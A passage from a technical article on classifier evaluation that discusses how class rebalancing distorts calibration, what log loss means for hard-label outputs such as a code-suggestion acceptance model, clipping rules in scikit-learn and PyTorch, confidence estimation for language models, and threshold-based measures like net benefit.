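At a threshold of 0.5, balancing raised accept recall, the share of malignant tumours found, from about 30% to between 69% and 75%, but lowered reject recall from 96% to between 74% and 78%. Lowering the unbalanced models' threshold to the prevalence, 19.2%, gave recalls in the same ranges without changing the probabilities.

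### Follow-up studies on other kinds of model

Logistic regression responds to balancing in an unusually simple way, so the result might not extend to more flexible models. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues tested six algorithms, including random forests and XGBoost (which both combine many decision trees), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024; final version in *Statistics in Medicine*, 2025). In all 18 simulated scenarios, models trained without a correction were calibrated at least as well as those trained with any of four kinds of resampling.

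Carriero and colleagues also found that recalibration did not always correct the miscalibration caused by balancing. In the logistic regression simulations, by contrast, refitting the intercept on the original data had brought the median calibration intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), a later follow-up using real patients, retrained clinical models on ten datasets totalling 605,842 patients, balancing the training data but not the test data. Compared with training on the original data, balancing lowered the median AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and worsened the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080.

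The next table shows where the simple formula works by comparing the calibration intercept it predicts with the intercepts that Andersen and colleagues measured.

| Outcome and model | Prevalence | Predicted | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 | −1.38 | −1.27 |
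| Survival of sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | 2.53 | −0.46 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

The sepsis model predicts survival, the common class, so balancing made its probabilities too low and the intercept positive. The model used only age, sex and the number of sepsis episodes, and the formula describes this model as well as it describes the logistic regressions.

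In the last two rows, undersampling again has roughly the predicted effect, but SMOTE has a much smaller effect. Oversampling also has a much smaller effect in the last row. This is probably because a flexible model can partly memorise the duplicated or artificial cases and raise the probabilities mainly around them. New patients seldom match those cases closely, so their probabilities rise less.

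Applying the formula to such a model would make its probabilities worse. For the oversampled model in the last row, subtracting 3.03 from the log-odds would make the odds about one-eighth of what they should be. Refitting the intercept on data with the original class mix avoids this. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a correction for random undersampling and oversampling. In its simulations and in data from a stroke trial, the corrected models generally did better than the uncorrected ones.

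One of Andersen and colleagues' models, a logistic regression for cardiovascular death, looks like an exception. Trained on the original data, it had an intercept of −3.30, and balancing barely changed that. The formula gives about the same value for a balanced model when around 3% of patients die, so the original training may already have included class weights. If so, this case doesn't show that balancing is harmless.

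Undersampling raised the AUROC of one random forest for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues balanced the classes only to equal numbers, so milder resampling might do less damage. They also did not fully test recalibration.

*Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* (2026) compares its results with the base-rate forecast, whose Brier score was about 0.10 at 11.4% prevalence. SMOTE worsened the Brier score of logistic regression from 0.076 to 0.130 and that of XGBoost from 0.080 to 0.112, so both models went from better than the base-rate forecast to worse than it.

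### Evidence on SMOTE

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on SMOTE and compares SMOTE with no resampling on many combinations of dataset and learning algorithm. SMOTE improved the geometric mean of the recalls for the two classes in 83.5% of combinations, but improved AUROC in only 49.7% and AUPRC in 34.3%. It worsened the Brier score in 470 of 636 combinations.

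These results are consistent with a method that mainly changes which cases fall above the threshold. That change raises the geometric mean of the recalls but does not affect AUROC, while the inflated probabilities that cause it worsen the Brier score. None of the 71 empirical studies that Intharah and colleagues audited reported a calibration measure, so most studies of such methods could not have detected this inflation.

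They also tested TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained for use on new tables. Across 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered its AUROC by a median of 0.017 and raised its Brier score by 0.012.

Some researchers balance the test set by accident. Intharah and colleagues estimate, from a random sample of 300 applications, that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it. The test set then has an artificial class mix and may contain copies of training cases, or synthetic cases derived from them. Intharah and colleagues cite an investigation of more than 20 studies that reported near-perfect scores for predicting preterm birth. The scores fell sharply when the investigators split the data before oversampling.

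### The case for balancing the training data

Balancing helps when a developer uses a weak learning algorithm and can't change its threshold, and Intharah and colleagues consider the gain in recall in that case well supported. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations at 1% prevalence, the median accept recall without balancing was 0% at a threshold of 0.5. Undersampling also reduces the computation needed for training, which can matter when there are billions of rejects. At 1% prevalence, it shrinks the training set to 2% of its original size.

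For a model that outputs probabilities, training on balanced data and keeping a threshold of 0.5 should, in theory, give the same labels as training on the original data and using a threshold of π, the prevalence of positives. Balancing multiplies the odds by $(1-\pi)/\pi$, so a balanced probability reaches 0.5 exactly when the original one reaches π. At 1% prevalence, that threshold makes sense only if a missed positive is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who sets the threshold directly can base it on the actual harm of each kind of error.

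Konan and colleagues found some evidence that the two methods differ in practice. They wanted similar recall for both classes, and compared balanced training with training at the natural rate, with and without a threshold tuned on validation data. The table shows accept recall minus reject recall, in percentage points.

| | ICLR, vision | ICLR, text | arXiv, vision | arXiv, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
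| Natural rate | −9.2 | −34.5 | −43.0 | −49.8 |
| Natural rate, tuned threshold | −6.0 | +27.9 | −10.8 | +8.7 |
| Balanced training | +1.8 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −1.6 |

Training on balanced data came closest to equal recalls in all four cases. Tuning the threshold overshot badly for the ICLR text model, perhaps because the best threshold for the validation papers wasn't the best for the more recent test papers. Balanced training therefore has a practical advantage for developers who need labels and can't keep retuning a threshold.

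The comparison is weaker evidence that balancing produces a better model, because it covers only the gap between the recalls, not how well each model ranked the papers. The balanced models' probabilities also matched real acceptance rates only after the log-odds shift.

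## What can log loss show when a classifier only answers accept or reject?

Log loss shows very little about a classifier that only answers accept or reject, because those answers have no probabilities attached. To compute log loss, a researcher must first choose a probability to stand for each label. If those probabilities are 1 for accept and 0 for reject, a single mistake makes log loss infinite. Values slightly below 1 and slightly above 0 keep it finite, but the result then depends only on the error rate and the values chosen. A recent study of AI code suggestions contains a column of log loss results computed this way.

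### Predicting whether developers accept code suggestions

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding assistant at a large technology company. The assistant shows suggested code in grey, and the developer accepts it with a keystroke or ignores it. If a model could predict rejections, the company could hide unwanted suggestions before they interrupt anyone.

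The data cover 66,239 suggestions to 113 developers over six months. Jiang and colleagues sorted them by date, trained on the first 80% and tested on the remaining 13,248. Their model, CSAP, is a small neural network with 12 inputs, such as the share of recent suggestions the developer accepted and the code editor's version. It outputs a probability and labels a suggestion "accept" if that probability is 0.5 or higher.

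They compared CSAP with Circuit Breaker, the company's existing filter, and with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a language model prompted with the same inputs to answer "accept" or "reject". They also built a balanced test set from all the accepts and an equal number of randomly chosen rejects.

| | CSAP, full set | Language model, full set | Circuit Breaker, full set | CSAP, balanced | Language model, balanced | Circuit Breaker, balanced |
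|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.973 | 0.864 | 0.574 | 0.922 | 0.493 | 0.384 |
| Accept precision | 0.858 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0.977 | 0.421 | 0.284 |
| Accept recall | 0.864 | 0.038 | 0.153 | 0.864 | 0.038 | 0.153 |
| Accept F1 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.917 | 0.070 | 0.199 |
| Reject precision | 0.986 | 0.904 | 0.874 | 0.878 | 0.496 | 0.420 |
| Reject recall | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.618 | 0.979 | 0.948 | 0.614 |
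| Reject F1 | 0.985 | 0.927 | 0.724 | 0.926 | 0.651 | 0.499 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.368 | 1.881 | 5.891 | 1.082 | 7.006 | 8.514 |

Accuracy is the average of the two recalls weighted by class prevalence, so the share of accepts in the full test set, π, can be calculated from the reported figures. For the language model, 0.864 = 0.038π + 0.951(1 − π), so π is about 9.5%. Circuit Breaker's figures give the same answer. A classifier that always answered reject would therefore have an accuracy of about 0.905, well above the language model's 0.864.

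Jiang and colleagues report that CSAP's accuracy is 12.6% higher than the language model's. It is 7.5% higher than the accuracy of always answering reject, still a large improvement that cuts the error rate from 9.5% to 2.7%. As a filter, CSAP would hide 98.5% of the suggestions developers rejected and 13.6% of those they accepted.

Both baselines did worse than random labels would. Developers accepted 7.5% of the suggestions that the language model labelled accept, compared with 9.5% of all suggestions. Circuit Breaker's accept labels were right only 4.1% of the time, and reversing all its labels would raise its balanced accuracy from 0.39 to 0.61. A filter in commercial use should not do this badly, so the test may not have reproduced how the company runs it.

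CSAP's accept recall is 0.864 on both test sets because they contain the same accepts, about 1,260. Its accept precision rises from 0.858 on the full set to 0.977 on the balanced set because balancing reduces the number of rejects that CSAP labels accept from about 180 to about 26. The precision of 0.858 is the relevant one for the company, whose developers reject nine suggestions in ten.

### What the cross-entropy column contains

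Cross-entropy is another name for log loss. For methods that give only a label, Jiang and colleagues state that they converted accept to a probability of 0.999999 and reject to 0.000001. A correct label then costs almost nothing, and each mistake costs:

$$-\ln 0.000001 = 13.8 \text{ nats}$$

The log loss of hard labels scored this way is 13.8 times the error rate. The language model gave only labels, so its figures should show this ratio. CSAP's figures show it too, although CSAP produces probabilities.

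| | Error rate | 13.8155 × error rate | Published cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAP, full set | 0.027 | 0.373 | 0.368 |
| Language model, full set | 0.136 | 1.879 | 1.881 |
| Circuit Breaker, full set | 0.426 | 5.885 | 5.891 |
| CSAP, balanced | 0.078 | 1.078 | 1.082 |
| Language model, balanced | 0.507 | 7.004 | 7.006 |
| Circuit Breaker, balanced | 0.616 | 8.510 | 8.514 |

Rounding accuracy to three decimals can shift the third column by up to 0.007, and every gap is smaller than that. The same rule fits all the cross-entropies that Jiang and colleagues report for other thresholds and for versions of CSAP with groups of inputs removed. It also fits 23 of the 24 pairs of changes in accuracy and cross-entropy that they list for removing inputs one at a time. The exception, for the average length of a developer's suggestions, may be a misprint.

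CSAP's results at nine decision thresholds are a second piece of evidence. On the full set, its cross-entropy falls from 0.604 at a threshold of 0.1 to 0.349 at 0.7, but log loss computed from probabilities can't change with the threshold. The drop also rules out the possibility that CSAP's probabilities were all close to 0 or 1.

Jiang and colleagues probably converted CSAP's probabilities to labels before scoring them. They don't say so, but the published figures are hard to explain any other way. If so, the cross-entropy column is accuracy in different units. It can't support their conclusion that CSAP's low cross-entropy indicates "superior calibration", since a model with the same labels and far worse probabilities would have the same score.

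### What the thresholds reveal about CSAP's probabilities

The results at different thresholds do contain some information about calibration. If $E$ is the share of cases that a model gets wrong, accept F1 gives the share that are true positives:

$$TP = \frac{F1 \times E}{2(1-F1)}$$

This and the prevalence are enough to reconstruct the confusion matrix at each threshold. CSAP labels about 11.6% of suggestions as accept at a threshold of 0.1 and about 8.9% at 0.9, so only about 2.7% of its probabilities lie between those values.

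Developers accepted roughly one in six of the suggestions in that middle range, and about 89% of those with a probability of 0.9 or more. The second figure would be above 90% if the probabilities were well calibrated, so CSAP's high probabilities appear slightly too high. This is expected, because Jiang and colleagues trained CSAP with class weights, which inflate the odds of the rarer class, although they give improved calibration as a reason for using the weights.

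The reconstruction gives only a lower bound on CSAP's missing log loss. Adding up the regret between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 with the earlier formula puts that bound at about 0.06 nats. The rest depends on how close the other 97% of CSAP's probabilities are to 0 or 1. Jiang and colleagues could compute the full log loss directly from CSAP's output.

### Choosing a fair probability for a label

CSAP's published cross-entropy of 0.368 is worse than the base-rate forecast's 0.314, but only because each label was given a probability of 0.999999. That implies one wrong label in a million, whereas CSAP is wrong once in 38 cases. With a probability of 0.99999, each mistake would add 11.5 nats to the total loss, and CSAP would score 0.307, slightly better than the base-rate forecast.

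If a researcher gives every label the same probability of being wrong, the best choice is the actual error rate, because the true probability minimises expected log loss. CSAP would then score 0.123. Since this probability is the same whichever label the model gave, the best possible score depends only on accuracy.

Using a separate probability for each label adds information. Developers accepted 85.8% of the suggestions that CSAP labelled accept and 1.4% of those it labelled reject. Giving the labels those two probabilities makes them a calibrated forecast with two groups, so its log loss is entirely refinement loss. CSAP labels about 9.6% of suggestions accept, which gives:

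$$0.096 \times 0.409 + 0.904 \times 0.074 = 0.106$$

Here 0.409 and 0.074 are the entropies of 85.8% and 1.4%. The next table shows the results of the same method for the other systems and for CSAP without the editor version as an input.

| | Error rate | Log loss at 0.999999 and 0.000001 | Log loss at observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAP | 2.7% | 0.368 | 0.106 |
| CSAP without editor version | 10.1% | 1.397 | 0.213 |
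| Always reject | 9.5% | 1.312 | 0.314 |
| Language model | 13.6% | 1.881 | 0.314 |
| Circuit Breaker | 42.6% | 5.891 | 0.304 |

CSAP without the editor version makes more mistakes than always answering reject, so its score in the middle column is worse. But it correctly labels 74% of the accepted suggestions, and its score in the last column is far better than the base-rate forecast's. The language model's labels contain almost no information about what developers accepted. Circuit Breaker's labels contain a little, but only because suggestions it labels reject are three times as likely to be accepted as those it labels accept.

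Estimating these frequencies from the test set itself favours each system slightly, but with 13,248 cases and only two frequencies to estimate, overfitting is a minor concern. A bigger problem is that the frequencies may change as the editor and the language model behind it are updated. In practice, a developer would estimate them from earlier data and check them on later data.

### Clipping in software

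Some classifiers produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 even when they aren't asked for labels. Software usually clips these probabilities, replacing them with values slightly above 0 or below 1. The amount of clipping determines the log loss penalty for a wrong prediction made with complete certainty, and it differs between libraries and even between versions of the same library.

In version 1.0, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss* clipped probabilities at $10^{-15}$. Version 1.2 changed the default to the machine precision of the input, according to scikit-learn's later documentation. Machine precision is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the computer can represent, so it depends on whether the probabilities are stored with 32 or 64 bits. The current version, documented in scikit-learn's *log_loss*, uses the same rule, but users can no longer set the value. RAPIDS's *log_loss*,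 a version for graphics processors, still defaults to $10^{-15}$. PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, limits the logarithm to a minimum of −100.

The table shows the effect of each rule on two sets of hard labels, CSAP's and one with an error rate of 8.33%.

| Rule | Cost of a certain mistake | CSAP's labels | Labels with 8.33% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001, as for CSAP | 13.8 | 0.37 | 1.15 |
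| scikit-learn since 1.2, 32-bit numbers | 15.9 | 0.42 | 1.33 |
| scikit-learn before 1.2; RAPIDS | 34.5 | 0.92 | 2.88 |
| scikit-learn since 1.2, 64-bit numbers | 36.0 | 0.96 | 3.00 |
| PyTorch | 100 | 2.66 | 8.33 |

Storing the same predictions in 32 bits instead of 64 would cut the log loss by more than half. When scikit-learn's maintainers removed the old setting in a code change by jeremiedbb, *MAINT Clean up deprecations for 1.5* (2024), they discussed whether to clip at all. One argued that the library should not modify users' predictions. Another also preferred to return infinity but worried that other parts of the software might rely on a finite result, and the maintainers kept the clipping.

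The last column matches a published result. Liu and colleagues, whose credit and marketing results appeared earlier, compared a decision tree with a random forest on a dataset of 1,728 cars, each labeled with one of four classes of acceptability.

| | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.9167 | 3.0035 |
| Random forest | 0.9039 | 0.3350 |

Liu and colleagues correctly attribute the tree's poor log loss to extreme overconfidence in its mistakes, but the size of the gap comes from the software. By default, scikit-learn keeps splitting a tree until each final group of training cases contains a single class, so the tree predicts every class with a probability of 0 or 1. Scikit-learn assigns a log loss of 36.04 to each mistake made with that certainty, and multiplying this by the tree's error rate of 8.33% gives 3.00. Before version 1.2, the same tree's log loss would have been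 2.88.

If the tree instead gave its chosen class a probability of 91.7% and split the remainder equally among the other three classes, its log loss would be about 0.38. The forest's 0.335 is still better, but the gap shrinks from 2.67 nats to about 0.04. The 91.7% comes from the test results, so the tree's estimated log loss is again slightly optimistic.

Readers can check for hard labels by dividing a reported log loss by the error rate. A result close to 13.8, 34.5 or 36.0 suggests that the probabilities were all 0 or 1 before clipping.

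### Estimating log loss from answers at random thresholds

An evaluator can estimate log loss from accept or reject answers if the threshold varies from case to case. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, using the same link between log loss and regret. For each case, the evaluator draws a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and learns only whether the classifier's hidden probability $p$ reaches it. If the correct answer is accept, the case scores $1/t$ when the classifier rejects it and 0 otherwise. If the correct answer is reject, the case scores $1/(1-t)$ when the classifier accepts it and 0 otherwise.

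The expected score for a true accept is $-\ln p$, by the integral worked out earlier for regret. This equals the case's log loss, and the expected score for a true reject also equals its log loss. One answer per case is therefore enough to estimate average log loss without bias, though the probability that produced an answer can't be recovered from that answer alone.

Plaud and colleagues show that, if the model is calibrated, the random thresholds add at most $1/N$ to the variance of the estimate, where $N$ is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, that is an extra standard error of up to 0.03 nats. The added variance is much larger for a model that makes confident mistakes. If the correct answer is accept and the model's hidden probability of accept is 1%, that case adds 78 times the average variance per case that the limit allows.

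The method works with language models whose interface lets users add a constant to the raw score for a chosen word. For example, if a user subtracts 2.2 from the score for "accept", the model gives that answer only if it originally assigned it a probability of at least 90%. Many interfaces don't offer this control, and it is unnecessary when the probabilities are available.

### Probabilities of the label tokens

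A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. If the answer is a single token, that token's probability is a natural choice for the predicted probability. The usual method is to divide each label's probability by the sum of the two. Jiang and colleagues could have done this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, since its weights are publicly available.

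Such probabilities can be very poor. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker et al., 2026) used them to predict whether readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given their earlier reactions. The study tested two sizes of the model Ministral 3 on 13,759 reactions, before and after fine-tuning on 57,185 others.

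| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reader's earlier reactions that were likes | 0.590 | 0.549 | 0.248 | 0.064 |
| Smaller model | 0.491 | 0.613 | 0.281 | 0.165 |
| Larger model | 0.536 | 0.587 | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned | 0.709 | 0.760 | 0.188 | 0.009 |
| Larger model, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.825 | 0.162 | 0.006 |

Before fine-tuning, both models had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for predicting 50% every time. The larger model was more accurate, but its probabilities were worse. Fine-tuning on the task corrected most of the miscalibration and also improved the ranking, which recalibration alone could not have done.

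Training a model to follow instructions may contribute to poor calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, a 2026 comparison of six models before and after such training, found that the training raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased ECE by 13.1% and the Brier score by 6.5%.

The prompt also affects the probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the probability of the same answers to the same questions in different contexts. After a bare question, the average probability was 0.15, and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.57. After the prompt that had produced the answer, the average probability was 0.73 and the AUROC was 0.76. A developer should therefore measure the probability with the same prompt that the classifier will use.

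Some interfaces list only the most likely tokens, so the probability of one label may be missing. *MoVa* (2025), a study of classifying moral values in text, gives the chosen label a probability of 1 if the opposite label isn't among the top 20 tokens. If a label given a probability of 1 is wrong even once, log loss is infinite unless the probabilities are clipped. A safer choice is to give the missing label the probability of the twentieth token, which is the most it could have had.

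### Repeated sampling

If token probabilities are hidden, a developer can ask the model the same question several times with random sampling on and use the share of accept answers as the estimated probability of accept. This also suits models that reason before answering. Their reasoning has usually determined the answer before they write the label, so the label's token probability is a poor guide to how often another attempt would end differently.

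Small samples give crude probabilities. With four answers, the estimate can only be 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the log loss is still infinite when all four answers are wrong. Adding one imaginary answer of each kind avoids the infinity, but then the lowest possible probability is 1/6, well above the 9.5% prevalence in the code-suggestion data. It is better to treat the number of accept answers as a label with five possible values and use other data to measure how often cases with each label are positive.

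*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared sampling with other methods using the model Qwen3-32B on four datasets, three of which have more than two classes. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct labels from incorrect ones. Cost is relative to asking for a label alone.

| | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
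|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |
| Probability of the label token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence for two best guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Average stated confidence over four answers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |

Measuring agreement among four answers cost four times as much as reading the token probability and did worse on both measures. Random numbers had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than all but one of the methods, which is another reason not to rank methods by ECE.

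Sampling works better for some models than others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models without instruction training were nearly always well calibrated when they answered immediately, even those with under a billion parameters. Later training or reasoning before the answer could break this calibration. On mathematics questions, models without instruction training were underconfident when they reasoned first.

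### Stated confidence

The third method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any interface, but the number usually refers to the label the model chose. If a model answers reject with 95% confidence, its probability of accept is 5%. Treating the 95% as the probability of accept would give a log loss of 3.00 nats instead of 0.05 when reject is correct.

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, made this conversion for nine models on three yes-or-no datasets. The converted numbers ranked the cases well for the stronger models, but for a typical model and dataset they had only six distinct confidence levels, and 58% of the cases shared the same one. Asking for three decimals made the ranking worse in all six combinations of model and dataset tested.

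Token probabilities had finer gradations but were available for only two of the nine models. Between 65% and 94% of these probabilities were above 99% confidence. The temperatures that corrected them ranged from 1.9 to 6.8, which would lower a probability of 99.9% to 97% and 73% respectively.

Sun and colleagues also asked each question in ten wordings and combined the stated probabilities using logistic regression. This improved the ranking in 9 of 25 combinations, mostly for weaker models, and needed ten times as many calls.

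A refinement that takes less compute uses the token probabilities of the stated number. When a model outputs "95%", it also assigns some probability to other digits, and Merdjanovska and colleagues average over these possibilities. On a set of film reviews, this increased the number of distinct values from 8 to 630. Average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed, so the main gain is a finer choice of thresholds.

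Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. *ConfTuner* (2025) extends proper scoring rules to words, so that a model whose answer has a 66.7% chance of being right does best by writing "67%". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training stated confidence can also improve confidence measured in other ways. On unfamiliar data, this training lowered the Brier score of confidence read from token probabilities from 0.312 to 0.228, and the ECE of confidence based on repeated answers from 0.305 to 0.182.

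A model can be well calibrated by one method and badly by another, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to name the method they tested. All three methods usually need recalibration on labelled cases. Sun and colleagues needed at least 40 labelled cases to recalibrate, on datasets where 62% to 66% of cases were positive. Forty random code suggestions would include only about four accepts, so a rare class needs a much larger sample.

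## When is log loss the wrong yardstick?

Log loss suits a researcher who doesn't know how people will use the probabilities. But researchers often know more, such as how serious each kind of error is, how many cases someone can act on, or how many of the labels are wrong. Each of these is a reason to doubt a ranking of classifiers by log loss.

### When the costs are known

Log loss adds up a model's regret over all cost ratios from 0 to 1, but a surgeon who operates whenever the risk is at least 10% faces only one of them. One model can have a lower log loss than another because it leads to better decisions at a threshold of 70%, and that advantage doesn't help the surgeon.

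Medical statisticians often use net benefit instead, which evaluates decisions at a single threshold $c$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{FP}{N}$$

The threshold $c$ determines how much a false positive counts against a true positive. At a threshold of 10%, $c/(1-c)$ is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and perfect decisions have a net benefit equal to the prevalence.

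Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, use it to criticise the Brier score. They imagine a disease that is dangerous if missed but easy to treat, such as cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. It affects 200 of every 1,000 patients. A sensitive test finds 190 of them and gives 400 false alarms. A specific test finds only 100 and gives 40 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefits are:

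$$\text{sensitive test: } 0.190 - \frac{0.400}{9} = 0.146 \qquad \text{specific test: } 0.100 - \frac{0.040}{9} = 0.096$$

Treating everyone gives 0.200 − 0.800/9 = 0.111, so acting on the specific test is worse than having no test.

The specific test has the better (lower) Brier score. It scores 0.14 against 0.41 for the sensitive test if the labels count as probabilities of 0 and 1, and 0.117 against 0.139 if each label gets the observed frequency of disease among patients with that label. With those same frequencies, log loss is also lower for the specific test (0.393 against 0.418), so the criticism applies to log loss too.

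Going back to accuracy or F1 doesn't help, because both are higher for the specific test (86% against 59% for accuracy, 0.59 against 0.48 for F1). In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) found the same problem in a cancer detection scenario, where F1 was highest for a test with greater specificity.

Assel and colleagues also compare a model that overestimates risk with one that underestimates it. The one that overestimates risk has the worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.154, but the higher net benefit at a 10% threshold, 0.116 against 0.099. They have used the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building models, but they object to using it to decide which test or model doctors should adopt.

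### Averaging over the plausible thresholds

Experts seldom agree on one threshold. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. The usual solution is a decision curve, which plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. ADNEX's curve is above both lines over the whole range. But two models' curves can cross, and in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues complain that advocates of decision curves then offer no overall measure for choosing between the models.

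In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores and colleagues reply to the 2017 criticism by restricting the range of thresholds. Net benefit is regret on another scale:

$$\text{net benefit}(c) = \pi - \frac{R(c)}{1-c}$$

Log loss and net benefit therefore measure the same thing over different thresholds. If the plausible thresholds run from $a$ to $b$, the researcher can add up regret over that interval alone. The calculation needs only ordinary log loss and a function, clip, that moves any value below $a$ up to $a$ and any value above $b$ down to $b$:

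$$\int_a^b \frac{R(c)}{c(1-c)}\,dc = \text{log loss}(\text{clip}(p)) - \text{log loss}(\text{clip}(y))$$

The last term is the score of a perfect forecaster under the same clipping, so it is the same for every model. The published theorem has this sign reversed. A bounded Brier score works the same way.

The next table shows the formula's results for the two tests at thresholds from 5% to 20%. "No test" gives every patient a probability of 20%.

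| | Sensitive test | Specific test | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.146 | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| Log loss | 0.418 | 0.393 | 0.500 |
| Log loss, thresholds from 5% to 20% | 0.083 | 0.116 | 0.137 |

The bounded score and net benefit both rank the sensitive test first. They differ on whether the specific test is worse than no test, because the bounded score is based on people using the probabilities and not the labels. After a negative result on the specific test, the risk of disease is still 11.6%. A surgeon with a 10% threshold who knew this would operate anyway, and so would do no worse than with no test.

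Flores and colleagues also tested bounded scores on models of breast cancer risk, using the disputed range of thresholds for offering tamoxifen, 1.66% to 3%. They compared two logistic regressions with two versions of XGBoost, one of which they had modified during training to suit a 2% threshold.

| | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with breast density | XGBoost | XGBoost modified for 2% |
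|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Log loss, thresholds from 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model has the worst ordinary log loss of the four but the best score within the relevant range of thresholds. The other three did worse in that range than using no model, because offering the drug to every woman would score at most 0.0137 on the bounded measure, whatever the prevalence. Their probabilities were probably too low, and recalibration might have closed much of the gap. The example is therefore better evidence for checking the relevant range than for using the modified model.

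Restricting the range leaves the score proper but not strictly proper, because changing a prediction within the region below $a$ or within the region above $b$ doesn't affect it. The advantage, as Flores and colleagues point out, is that the model has to be calibrated only within the band. Choosing the band also takes judgement, but no more than using a decision curve does.

A single threshold may be wrong even for one type of decision. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) gives the example of a biopsy, where patients should have different thresholds because their risk of infection differs. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) considers decisions that lie on a continuum and proves that a weighted form of net benefit gives the likelihood, and therefore log loss, if the weights are uniform. Weights of $t(1-t)$, where $t$ is the threshold, give the Brier score. In these cases, an average over thresholds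 describes the decision, and only the choice of weights is in dispute.

### When only the top cases count

Some decisions have a quota. An intensive care unit with five free beds will give them to the five patients who need them most, whether their predicted risk is 90% or 9%.

If exactly $K$ cases get a positive label, a model with $TP$ true positives has $K - TP$ false positives. Its net benefit then rises with $TP$ and depends on nothing else about the model. Flores and colleagues conclude that precision among the top $K$ cases, or the share of all positives found there, ranks models correctly when the quota $K$ is known.

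Even when two models are both calibrated, the less useful one here can have the better log loss. Model C from the earlier example gives 900 of 2,900 cases a 30% probability of being accepts and the rest 1%. Model D gives 50 cases an 80% probability and the rest 8.8%. C has the better log loss, 0.228 against 0.301. The table shows how many accepts each would find on average if ties are broken at random.

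| Cases someone can follow up | Accepts found by C | Accepts found by D |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 40 |
| 168 | 50 | 50 |
| 900 | 270 | 115 |

D is better for anyone who can follow up fewer than about 168 cases. C also has the higher AUROC, 0.84 against 0.57, because AUROC reflects performance across every possible quota. AUROC is therefore reasonable when the quota is unknown or varies, but a poor guide when it is 50.

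The quota argument assumes that more than $K$ cases deserve action. Suppose a team using model D can follow up 500 cases, but a case is worth the effort only if its probability is at least 20%. The first 50 qualify. The other 450 each have a probability of 8.8%, so they contain about 39 accepts and 411 false alarms. At a 20% threshold, four false alarms cancel out one accept, so following up those 450 cases does more harm than good. The team needs the probabilities to know that it should stop at 50, because the ranking only shows which cases come first. A hospital deciding whether to pay for a sixth bed needs probabilities for the same reason.

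### One bad label can cost 6.9 nats

If a model gives a case a 99.9% chance of being an accept and the recorded label is reject, that case adds 6.9 nats to the total log loss. Sometimes the model is right and the label is wrong. Then, the higher the probability the model gave to the correct class, the larger the loss.

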